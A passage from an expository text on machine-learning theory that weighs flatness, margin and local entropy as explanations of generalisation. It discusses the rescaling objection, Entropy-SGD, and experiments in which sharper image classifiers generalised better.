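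The calculation also shows that solutions with large margins tend to have dense surroundings and lie near the average of all solutions. The local entropy around a maximum-margin solution peaks at a distance of 0.285, where most other solutions lie. Solutions with smaller margins have fewer others at every distance up to 0.285, so most solutions are further away from them. These calculations used random labels, so they describe how solutions are arranged but not their generalisation errors.

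Baldassi and colleagues (2023) trained students with a negative margin, which tolerates slightly wrong answers on the training patterns, and then tested them in the usual way. The teacher had a margin of zero. Even with very negative margins, the students generalised well if the algorithm had reached a wide flat region. This was clearest with focusing BP, while the results of gradient descent and simulated annealing depended on their settings.

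This experiment shows that solutions can generalise well even when training does not require a margin. It does not separate the effect of flatness from that of margin, because the solutions of focusing BP were well inside the flat region and so probably had much larger margins than training required. Separating the two would require comparing solutions with the same margin and the same overlap with the average but different local entropies. The Bayesian formula implies that such solutions should have equal errors in the matched teacher-student perceptron.

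Margin is also an incomplete explanation. In the calculation with overparametrised students, raising the minimum margin improved the average only when the student had enough weights. *Unveiling the structure* also points out that margin has no straightforward definition for the hidden units of a deep network, whereas one can measure flatness in any network by changing its weights. Flatness is therefore the more widely applicable measure, though this does not show that it causes good generalisation.

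### The rescaling objection

A different objection is that flatness may not be well defined. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh and colleagues, 2017) showed that a minimum of a continuous network can be made to look arbitrarily sharp or flat without changing what the network computes. The paper used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged.

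The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, with one weight u into the unit and one weight v out of it. For an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, let the loss be ½(uv − 1)². The loss is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = 0.1, v = 10, and the two networks compute the same function. The largest curvature of the loss at a minimum is u² + v², which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second.

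*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) notes that the rescaling objection would also count against gradients, since the same rescaling changes their size, yet gradient-based training works. But the paper also gives a reason to distrust curvature as a sign of generalisation, because methods that keep weights small, such as L2 regularisation, should increase the measured sharpness even though people use them to improve generalisation.

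Another reply is to fix the scale of the weights before measuring flatness. The 2019 study of wide flat minima kept the length of each unit's weight vector constant. The 2021 study of overparametrised networks normalised each ReLU unit and moved the scaling factor up to the next layer. It also matched the hidden units of two networks before measuring the distance between the networks.

This form of the objection does not apply to binary weights. A weight of ±1 cannot be rescaled, and each flipped weight adds exactly 1 to the Hamming distance. Swapping two hidden units gives another solution with the same number of neighbouring solutions at every distance.

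Dinh and colleagues also made a more general point, which does apply to binary weights. Describing the same set of functions with different coordinates can change which minima look flat. In the earlier three-weight problem, the solutions, ++− and +−+, differ in two weights, so they are not neighbours. Describing each configuration by w₁, w₂ and the product w₂w₃ instead makes them neighbours without changing the perceptron, because both have a product of −1 and they differ only in w₂.

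Measuring distance between the weights themselves makes sense in a single-layer perceptron because this distance determines how often two configurations disagree. At distance d, they disagree on a fraction (1/π) arccos(1 − 2d) of random patterns, which is 6.4% at d = 0.01. Solutions in a dense region therefore also give similar answers. This justification is weaker with several layers, because the number of differing weights no longer determines how often two networks disagree.

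The Bayesian argument does not depend on the choice of coordinates. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) explains that such arguments use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and stays the same when the coordinates change. Flatness can change with the coordinates, so arguments about the divergence and arguments about flatness do not automatically support each other.

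The training method Entropy-SGD applies local entropy to networks with continuous weights by replacing the loss L(W) with −ln ∫ exp[−βL(W′) − (γ/2)|W − W′|²] dW′. This has the same form as the local free entropy used for binary weights, with an integral instead of a sum, so it also favours wide regions, but continuous weights lack the fixed unit of distance that binary weights have. Musso (2020), in *Partial local entropy and anisotropy in deep weight spaces*, questions whether the smoothing should treat all directions alike, since layers have different roles and different amounts of gradient noise. In his image-classification tests, smoothing over only some of the weights gave better results than smoothing over all of them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says that ordinary stochastic gradient descent may already favour wide regions because of its uneven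 noise, but calls the relationship between flatness and generalisation "subtle".

### Sharp networks that generalise well

Measures of sharpness that do not change under layer-by-layer rescaling remove the original objection, but with them the link to generalisation can reverse. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with and without common methods for improving generalisation. These included augmentation, which adds rotated and cropped images, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. They also included sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights and was designed to find flatter minima.

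Each method trained ten networks from the same ten starting points. The table gives the averages for ResNet18, a standard image network, on the ten-class data set CIFAR-10. A higher value of either sharpness measure means a sharper minimum, even for the measure called "relative flatness".

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
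| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks had the lowest test accuracy, and the sharpest had the highest. Weight decay roughly doubled the sharpness with almost no effect on accuracy. On the harder data set TinyImageNet, however, SAM alone produced slightly flatter networks than the baseline and raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that, among networks trained without these methods, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. The link between flatness and generalisation can therefore hold among networks trained in the same way but disappear or reverse when different ways of training are compared.

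Part of the reversal may arise because both measures depend on the slope or curvature of the training loss, which shrinks as a network becomes more confident in correct answers. The baseline networks were badly overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.186, compared with 0.014 for the networks trained with augmentation and SAM. The baseline networks may therefore look flat partly because of their confidence. Local entropy depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so confidence does not affect it.

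In a simpler experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the networks became sharper but still classified every test point correctly. When they kept the circles apart and assigned random labels to some of the points, the networks became sharper still and their test accuracy generally fell. Sharpness can therefore reflect either a task that requires a precise boundary or the memorisation of random labels.

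Comparing flatness between tasks is therefore misleading. The teacher-student experiments avoid this problem by comparing solutions that fit the same patterns with the same kind of network. Even there, the result depends on every solution being equally likely to be the teacher. If teachers came mostly from a special class of isolated configurations, a student could generalise better by choosing a solution from that class than by moving towards the average of all solutions.
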